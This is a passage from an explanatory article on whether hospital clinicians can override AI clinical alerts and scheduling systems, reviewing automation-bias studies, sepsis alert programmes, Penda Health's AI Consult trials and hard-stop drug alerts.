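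The sample is also small. Even if Black Book had drawn it at random, the 38% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and TechTarget doesn't explain how the firm recruited the nurses. The firm called an earlier report on nurse managers, Black Book Research's *Nurses Week Report* (2026), "vendor-agnostic", which is reassuring about its independence from software companies but doesn't address its sampling. The August survey is useful mainly because its nurses described similar pressures even though, as far as TechTarget's account shows, they did not come to it through a union campaign.

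A third of the nurses said they had become less willing to report a near miss, an error that could have harmed a patient but did not. If that is accurate, monitoring could hide some of the evidence a hospital needs to discover that its alerts are bad. The survey also found that 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts, so a low number of overrides in the log may not mean that nurses agree with the software.

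### The time an override takes

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care and rapid-response nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, yet hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one. The policy did not require them to treat the patient in response. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors its tools and that decisions stay with the care team.

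Checking an alert can still take a long time. Mitchell had earlier told the magazine of National Nurses United (2024), a nurses' union, that a false alert could take him close to an hour, because he had to call the attending physician and then both had to write a report. A nurse with several other patients may find it quicker to draw the blood than to establish that the draw is unnecessary. In the Black Book survey, 57% of nurses said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff.

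A hospital can reduce this pressure without changing who has authority, for example by accepting a one-line reason for an override or guaranteeing that a physician will call back within ten minutes. Cutting staff can make the pressure worse, because time spent on an override then leaves less time for other patients.

### Fear of blame

Beebe expected discipline if she overrode the alert and turned out to be wrong, and she had much less to fear from following it. A nurse who follows the protocol and harms a patient can at least tell her manager that she did what the hospital asked, but if she overrides it, she has to defend her own decision. She may therefore follow an alert to protect herself even when she thinks it is probably false.

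National Nurses United wants clinicians to have the right to override AI "without the threat of discipline or discharge" when doing so is clinically appropriate and within their scope of practice. However, none of the nurses in these accounts identified a colleague disciplined for overriding a clinical alert. The closest allegation comes from WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026), in which a union president said that a scheduling app was "incorrectly disciplining nurses" but gave no details.

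Punishments may be rare because nurses seldom dare to override the AI, or because hospitals seldom punish them when they do. The public evidence doesn't show which. Even a mistaken fear of punishment can change how nurses behave, so a hospital that never intends to punish an honest override has good reason to tell its nurses so.

### Nobody with the power to say yes

In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a US policy research centre, Wells and Park (2026) describe a different problem, in which the nurse cannot find anyone able to change the system's decision. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. She works a shift she had asked not to work, because nobody on the staff could override the AI scheduling system.

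The hospital company HCA Healthcare developed the scheduling system Timpani with the data company Palantir. HCA uses it in more than 130 hospitals, according to the Mexican newspaper El Financiero. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom researchers call Luke, told them that nobody at his facility could change Timpani's schedules. He said that a team in Nashville controlled them and that staff could reach the team only through the app. HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override a schedule when patients' needs require it. In Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*, the company also says that a manager reviews each automatically generated schedule.

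Both could be right if managers have the power but rarely use it, or if staff don't know whom to ask. A scheduling program affects how much time nurses have to question clinical decision support, though it isn't decision support itself because it gives no advice about a patient. Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse at an HCA facility in Florida, said in WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) that Timpani had reduced the number of staff starting a shift and had delayed laboratory tests, medication and patient assessments. Palantir has previously called the union's claims baseless and said its software helps hospitals and prevents deaths.

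Wells and Park held eight focus groups with only 16 registered nurses in six states between April and June 2026, followed by a September workshop with about 60 nurses. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, which Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes as one of the most forceful labour voices against AI in its members' workplaces, though the union does not reject AI altogether. HCA said comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effect.

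HCA is right if the question is how often these problems occur, and Wells and Park acknowledge that they cannot tell. But a focus group can show how a problem arises, and Luke's account is specific enough for HCA to check it at his facility. AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes the institute's health research as "action-oriented", which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but not to dismiss what the nurses described.

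### How much the surveys can settle

The union's own surveys are larger. The one in *Nurses vs. AI* covered 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% of them said AI had prompted them to make care or staffing choices they believed were against patients' interests. In that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor.

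The 17% who may override AI are a share of the roughly 250 nurses who had already reported a conflict, not of everyone surveyed. About 160 nurses, or 16% of everyone surveyed, could not override it or needed permission. That would still be a serious problem if it held across US hospitals, but nurses who distrust AI may have been more likely to answer.

In the union's 2024 survey, 40% of nurses in facilities where automated systems predicted patients' outcomes and risks said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment (reported in Advisory Board, 2024). This doesn't show that they had to act on the scores, since a nurse who can't alter a sepsis score may still be free to ignore it.

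The published evidence also overlaps, so a reader who counts each article separately will overestimate the number of independent cases. Beebe appears in the Wall Street Journal, the union's magazine and Scientific American, and Mitchell appears in both the union's magazine and Scientific American. Wells and Park write that nurses often have no guidance about who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They cite the union's 2024 survey and a February 2026 Scientific American article, which is apparently the article containing Hart's story, published under another title.

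### The hospitals' answer

UC Davis, St. Rose, Kaiser and HCA all say, more or less, that their tools support staff and people keep the final decision. Some evidence supports this. Hart did refuse, a physician supported him, and the woman did not get the fluid. UC Davis tested the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and then stopped using it.

Hospitals can also introduce AI in a way that leaves nurses more freedom. Brigham & Women's Hospital in Boston installed a warning system called Concern, which estimates a patient's risk partly from how often nurses check on the patient and what they write. Hospital leaders assured hesitant nurses that the system was there to support their judgment, and an alert prompts nurses to work out what is happening. Patricia Dykes, a research director there, told the Journal that early warning tools can increase nurses' autonomy. A nurse who suspects a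 problem but can't yet prove it may find it easier to get a physician to the bedside if the software has also flagged the patient.

Automation bias may explain some of the compliance that others attribute to pressure from managers. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Michigan, said that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

The hospitals' answer is still incomplete, because it describes the authority nurses have on paper. Beebe is an experienced nurse and a union representative, so if she misunderstood the rule at UC Davis, less experienced colleagues could easily have made the same mistake. Her union role could also have inclined her to describe the rule at its strictest. UC Davis could have largely settled the matter by publishing the sepsis protocol and its instructions to nurses.

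Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how common it is for optional advice to become compulsory in practice. To get one, researchers would need a random sample of hospitals, including some without unions. They would compare each hospital's written protocol with what its nurses and physicians believe it requires, and measure how long it takes to get a physician's approval at night. Personnel records could show how often an override led to discipline, and whether hospitals treated nurses differently when following the AI caused harm.

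Alert logs would help, but they would not show why nurses follow flags. Nurses might follow 95% of them because the model is excellent, because they trust it or because they are afraid to override it. The researchers would therefore have to ask nurses, confidentially and soon after each flag, what they would have done if the choice had been entirely theirs. A case would count as de facto compulsion if a nurse followed the flag against her own judgment and gave a target, a manager or fear of discipline as the reason. A hospital could test this further by removing nurses' names from its monthly reports on some wards but not others, and comparing how often nurses in the two groups overrode flags they doubted.

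## What do clinicians do with advice they may ignore?

A nurse under no pressure from others can still handle a sepsis flag badly. She may follow a false flag and treat a patient she would otherwise have judged free of infection (wrong acceptance), or close a correct flag and leave an infected patient untreated (wrong dismissal). An advisory rule permits both errors, and a hospital that tries to reduce one can easily increase the other.

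### Measuring both errors

Researchers can measure these errors by asking clinicians for an answer, showing them the AI's answer, and then letting them change their minds. The wrong acceptance rate is how often clinicians switch to the AI's answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. The wrong dismissal rate is how often they don't switch when they were wrong at first and the AI was right.

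The invented counts below cover 100 disagreements about whether a patient has sepsis.

| | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept their own answer | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, clinician wrong at first (80 cases) | 48 | 32 | Wrong dismissal: 32 of 80, or 40% |
| AI wrong, clinician right at first (20 cases) | 6 | 14 | Wrong acceptance: 6 of 20, or 30% |

These clinicians corrected 48 errors and made 6 new ones, so their average accuracy rose, which obscures the harm the advice did to six patients. They also overrode the AI 46 times and were right in only 14 of those cases. If a worse AI had been wrong in 80 of the 100 disagreements, and the clinicians had accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice at the same rates, 56 of their 64 overrides would have been right. A hospital therefore can learn little about clinicians' judgment from a count of overrides unless it also knows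 how often the AI was wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured how often 46 physicians working in dermatology wrongly accepted or wrongly dismissed an AI's advice. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answer of a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) with the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the model was wrong, a wrong acceptance rate of 35%. They failed to adopt the model's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and the model was right, a wrong dismissal rate of 36%. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

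### Accepting wrong advice

Researchers can plant errors in the advice to test more directly whether clinicians accept wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Nobody had to consult the recommendations, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

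Graders who did not know which group each physician was in gave average scores of 84.9% to the group with sound advice and 73.3% to the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Part of that gap may reflect the absence of correct advice rather than harm from wrong advice, because the first group got correct advice on the three cases where the second group got errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot separate the two effects. However, the scores average all six cases, so the gap on the three altered cases was probably wider than 14 points. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the trial included no untrained physicians. The training did not prevent physicians'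 errors, but it may have reduced them.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared physicians with and without AI. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and the researchers randomly chose which consultations came with diagnostic suggestions on screen. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. When the software's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it and 38.8% where it was hidden, so many of these mistakes would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. One author works for the company that makes the software.

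In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's own mistakes instead of planted ones. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three forms of advice. GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of cases, depending on the form. Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed it 25% to 31% of the time when it was wrong. Those who saw a ranked list of five possibilities followed the top-ranked diagnosis much more often when it was wrong, 63% to 80% of the time.

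AI can also mislead clinicians when it flags nothing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study in which radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 where the AI had missed a cancer. According to Sánchez, the ten British readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers without AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the drop could be smaller in ordinary practice.

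Sepsis models also miss patients. Sánchez notes that the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes in its independent test. If a nurse relaxes because there is no flag, automation bias can harm her patient as much as if she had followed a false flag. Override rules don't help in that case because she has no recommendation to override.

Experience gives clinicians some protection against incorrect AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. The study had only nine readers, but *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such experiments,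 also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

Experience only partly protected the 27 radiologists in an older mammography experiment that Sánchez describes. The researchers invented the "AI" suggestions and made the first ten correct to build trust. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

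Few of these experiments tested nurses. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* is a pilot study of mostly nurses. Participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. Apparently, a nurse can doubt a recommendation and still follow it, even when no manager is involved. The paper contrasts its result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mostly on their own judgment.

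Trainee radiologists in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also sometimes acted against their own judgment. They classified some breast images correctly despite a conflicting AI estimate, but in 19.4% of those cases they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate.

Some studies report much lower rates, partly because they calculate them differently. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists lost accuracy after seeing AI advice in 0.6% of observations. The denominator is all observations, including the many in which the AI was right and was very unlikely to mislead anyone. The rate fairly measures how often this tool does harm, but it does not show what pathologists do when the tool is wrong.

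The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI, they dropped a correct judgment 38 times and corrected a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure did not make them drop correct judgments more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

### Whether explanations help

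In an earlier randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Accuracy was about 73% without AI and fell to about 62% when a deliberately biased model gave advice. Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting what had influenced the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that these visual explanations did not eliminate the effect, although hospitals often hope that explanations will let staff catch bad recommendations.

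Later results are mostly similar. The radiology society RSNA describes an experiment that compared local explanations, which highlight part of the image, with global ones, which cite similar past cases. When the AI was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Local explanations made good advice more convincing, but neither kind helped many physicians catch bad advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports research in which heatmaps laid over mammograms could make the AI's errors more persuasive.

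Citations can have the same effect. Chanda and colleagues found that physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer came with a source they thought supported it, compared with only 2 of 25 cases without such a source. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources after seeing the answer, so those already inclined to agree may have rated them more generously.

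Spitzer and colleagues found a more encouraging result, with radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. But they followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, roughly as often as radiologists who saw little or no reasoning, so the reasoning probably did not help them catch errors. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, although that analysis dropped many of the cases where AI made the most difference.

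A warning about a particular recommendation looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a randomised trial. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's, although the plausible range ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings came from three other language models, so physicians who heeded a red light were still relying on AI, and the light would be green if all the models made the same mistake.

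### Dismissing right advice

Clinicians do not always trust software more than people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion that came from either AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if that opinion had come from AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

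Rejecting advice from an accurate AI can lead to wrong diagnoses. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and rejected its recommendation in 104 of those. Only 33 of the 104 final diagnoses were right. Professors of otology (ear medicine) rejected about a third of conflicting recommendations, compared with a sixth for senior trainees, but even the professors were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections.

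In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis, while in only about 8% a correct suggestion led them to fix an error. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision that the AI agreed with, which is hard to explain as confidence in their own judgment.

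Ward alerts are usually less accurate than these image models, and staff override most of them. The best-known estimates concern drug-safety alerts and are several years old, so they are only a rough guide to current AI. Nanji and colleagues (2018) found that prescribers at a large academic hospital overrode about 73% of medication alerts. The researchers judged about 60% of the overrides they reviewed appropriate. In intensive care, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged about 82% of overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug harm followed roughly 17 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 3 of every 100 appropriate ones.

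On these figures, most overrides were reasonable. But even where 82% were appropriate, nearly one in five was a mistake, and staff who dismiss dozens of alerts in a shift will find it hard to notice which ones.

### Two sepsis alerts that staff could decline

Sepsis teams have had better results with alerts that staff find credible. Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which combines a patient's history, symptoms and laboratory results. When it alerted clinicians at five hospitals, they were expected to evaluate the patient and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that TREWS flagged nearly 32,000 cases over two years. Clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of them and confirmed 38% as sepsis. TREWS also showed which factors had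 triggered each alert, which the researchers thought was one reason clinicians used it.

In retrospect, 9,805 patients had sepsis, and TREWS had identified 82% of them, or about 8,000. By a rough calculation, clinicians had confirmed nearly 11,000 alerts. The two counts may use different definitions of sepsis, but the gap between them is a reason not to assume that every confirmation was correct.

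Adams and colleagues (2022) compared patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose clinicians dismissed the alert, confirmed it later or never answered it. The first group had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner, after adjustment for how they presented and how ill they were, and their death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower.

This comparison does not prove that complying with the alert saved lives. When a patient has a high fever and falling blood pressure, a physician will probably confirm the alert within minutes and order antibiotics she might have ordered anyway. She may dismiss the alert for a patient whose sepsis looks like heart failure, and that patient may do worse because the illness is harder to recognise and treat. Sorting patients by how quickly staff answered therefore also sorts them by how obvious their sepsis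 was. Staff on a quiet ward can also answer alerts and give drugs sooner, and a patient who dies an hour after an unanswered alert automatically counts among the slow responses.

The researchers could adjust for differences in the medical record, but not for everything a physician saw at the bedside. Even if prompt confirmation did help, it helped patients whose clinicians believed the alert. A rule requiring treatment after every alert would mainly extend treatment to patients whose clinicians doubted the alert, including many without sepsis, and these patients might not benefit.

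UC San Diego's COMPOSER gave nurses a larger role. Brooks (2024), in *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, explains that the alert went to the emergency nurse, who decided whether to pass it to the physician immediately. The nurse might hold it back if a sepsis work-up had already started or other facts suggested a different illness. The physician saw only a small blue cross in the record. The team chose nurses because they have the most contact with patients and each looked after at most four, while a physician might have more than a dozen. Gabriel Wardi, a physician who co-authored the research, told colleagues that an alert "doesn't mean you start treatment, but you at least consider it".

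The researchers studied more than 6,000 sepsis patients at two emergency departments, comparing the 705 days before the launch with the 145 days after it. In-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 17%, and completion of the sepsis bundle rose by 10%. The analysis compared whole periods, which avoids sorting patients by how staff responded. But other things may have changed between the periods, and the earlier one began in January 2021, during a severe wave of Covid-19.

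The team had also run the model silently for nine months to find its mistakes, and had revised the alert with bedside nurses. If COMPOSER did save lives, it did so while nurses were free to hold back an alert. A hospital that copied only the software might not get the same result.

### Accountability for accuracy

People might make both errors less often if they expected to have to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this with students in a simulated cockpit. The students monitored gauges with a computer aid that sometimes missed a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. The gauges were reliable, so a student who checked them could catch either mistake. The researchers told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part they had to justify.

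Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. They noticed more of the problems that the aid had missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for narrower parts of the task, such as speed, did not bring the same improvement. In an earlier, smaller study of airline pilots by some of the same researchers, telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference, although pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

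No published experiment appears to have repeated this comparison with clinicians, and none of the clinical trials above varied what participants were accountable for. Nurses and physicians already have professional duties that the students did not, so an extra demand for justification might have little effect. It could also increase their fear of blame.

The result with students still suggests a problem with how hospitals use alert data. A monthly list of late antibiotics makes a nurse accountable for speed. If the hospital reviews only overrides, as in the Kansas template, she has to explain why she departed from the AI but never why she followed it. To hold her accountable for accuracy, the hospital would also have to review flags she followed, including those that led to two litres of unnecessary fluid. In a 2026 opinion article that Sánchez discusses, Sokol similarly recommends that individual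 clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and "the system produced it" would not count as a reason.

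## What happens when overriding is blocked or made costly?

A hospital that worries about staff wrongly dismissing warnings can make them acknowledge each one, require a reason for overriding it, or block the order until someone else agrees. The main studies of AI have tested only the first. The evidence on the other two comes from older software that applies fixed rules, such as "these two drugs are dangerous together", and does not estimate a patient's risk.

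### Warnings that staff must acknowledge

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. The first version of Penda's AI Consult, a tool built on a large language model, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, which is level 1 on the six-level scale. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct feedback.

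In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs in the background and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes at each stage of a visit. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red warning, which is level 3, interrupts the clinician, who must view and acknowledge it before continuing but does not have to change anything.

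*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians access to the tool. For both groups, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last check in at least one category was red. The AI ran silently for clinicians without access. At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, which suggests that the pop-ups alone changed little. But the software was slow in those weeks and red alerts did not always appear, so this was a poor test of acknowledgement.

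Penda fixed the software and, from March, pushed clinicians to use it. Colleagues coached them, and managers sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Penda describes the rankings as positive encouragement, and Korom and colleagues report no penalties, but a clinician near the bottom knew that her employer was counting the warnings she left unresolved. The written rule was still level 3, but clinicians were under some of the pressure that a target for agreeing with the AI would create.

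Independent physicians then rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had used AI. From March, the AI group made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month the reductions were only 6% and 4%, which could have been due to chance. The larger reductions came after the pressure began, but also after the repairs and a month of practice, and the study cannot separate these causes.

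OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the records. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The raters also judged care from the written notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, which was not a statistically significant difference. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without.

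The strongest argument for a stricter rule comes from Penda's safety reports. In three of the seven reports from the AI group, heeding AI Consult's warnings would probably have prevented or reduced harm. In one of these cases, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because Penda was not yet tracking acknowledgements. A binding rule would not have helped if the alerts never appeared on the screen.

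The ratings also show that a binding rule could have stopped clinicians who had made no error. Physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46% of visits where the final diagnosis check was red, and a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red. Errors in the choice of tests were about as common after a red result (29%) as after a green one (31%), so a clinic would have had no good reason to enforce those warnings. These figures leave out red alerts that clinicians had already resolved, which may have been the more accurate ones. One clinician complained that the AI kept showing red for an injection even after he had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. He could carry on at level 3, but a hard stop would have kept the patient waiting.

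### A randomised trial without extra pressure

A trial designed around patients' outcomes followed within days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, accepted by Nature Medicine in June 2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an almost identical version of AI Consult. The officers could accept, change or disregard the tool's advice, and the trial added no incentives or enforcement.

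The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the AI group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. But experts who reviewed 2,000 records rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had used AI. Some officers without the tool may have learned from it in the earlier rollout, which would have reduced the difference between the groups.

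A panel of Kenyan family physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. The panel judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4%.

Supporters of compulsion could reasonably cite these figures, since clinicians were neglecting advice that was mostly good. Agweyu and colleagues accept that uneven use may have weakened the tool's effect on patients. But compulsion would also have forced clinicians to follow the 42 alerts that the panel thought unsafe or inappropriate. A rule to follow red alerts would also have been hard to write, because it would have had to specify how much of the advice was compulsory. Clinicians ignored the advice altogether in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the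 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of its authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the research.

### Reasons that staff must write

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tested a comply-or-explain rule (level 4) with rule-based software in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. Their trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and examined antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections that did not call for antibiotics under the guidelines. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, some or all of three measures: an on-screen warning with a list of other treatments, a requirement that clinicians who still wanted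 the antibiotic write a justification in the patient's record, and an email comparing each clinician with the best performers.

MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among clinicians who had to write a justification, and from 19.9% to 3.7% among those who were emailed the comparison. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, so more than half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Beyond that, the required justification reduced the rate by about 7 percentage points and the emailed comparison by about 5. MDedge does not list the warning with alternatives among the measures that clearly beat the control group, so requiring a justification seems to have had an effect that suggesting alternatives did not.

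The effect of the required reason did not last. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, checked prescribing 12 months after the measures ended. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that inappropriate prescribing had risen again and that only the clinicians who had received comparisons with their peers still did significantly better than the control group. Clinicians may have been avoiding the trouble or embarrassment of writing a reason, without changing their minds about antibiotics. Penda saw signs of more durable learning, at least while the tool was running. The share of visits in which the AI's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and barely changed in the other group.

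*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of trials in children, found that accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools on their own.

A hospital should be careful about applying this to a sepsis flag. The American clinicians had to justify a treatment that the guidelines advised against, so those who gave up the treatment rather than justify it were usually right. A nurse who gives up on typing out why a flag is wrong starts a treatment, even though she may well have been right that the patient didn't need it.

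### Orders that the computer blocks

The best-known trial of a hard stop also used rule-based software. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues ran it at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*). It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin.

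The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned anyone who prescribed the two drugs together, as was already normal. In the other group, the computer blocked the second order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Prescribers could get past the block only by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. The arrangement was therefore mostly level 5, with a small level 4 exception.

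Prescribers responded as the researchers wanted, by not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 57% of the 194 blocks. In the control group, the figure was 13.5% of the 148 orders that would have triggered a block. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

Four patients in the hard-stop group went without drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The hospital's ethics board stopped the trial after about six of its planned seven months. At the outset, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether denying it to the control group was ethical.

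The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, said nobody was harmed. But about one in 13 of the 52 patients affected by the blocks had treatment delayed or missed. It is also not known how many bleeds the hard stop prevented, because the researchers had not reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs. Strom and Schinnar concluded that it was unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

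Both results could come from one alert because of how success was measured. After ten minutes, a prescriber who drops a dangerous order looks the same as one who gives up on a necessary drug. Hospitals make the same mistake if they judge a binding AI rule by its compliance rate.

Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared rule-based drug-interaction alerts at two hospitals, only one of which sorted them by severity. According to the summary in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that sorted them and 34% at the other. Sorting may well help clinicians notice the alerts that matter. But a hard stop would also produce exactly 100% acceptance, because nobody can decline an alert that blocks the order. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the hospitals could also explain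 part of the gap.

The 2018 review of hard stops by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues covered both their efficacy and their unintended consequences, but research on computer alerts in general is weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a later and broader review, assessed 13 randomised trials and found that only two had concealed which group the next participant would join. Only 12 of the 56 before-and-after studies it assessed had allowed for seasonal changes. If a hospital introduces an alert in February and counts fewer infections in June, the end of winter may explain the drop.

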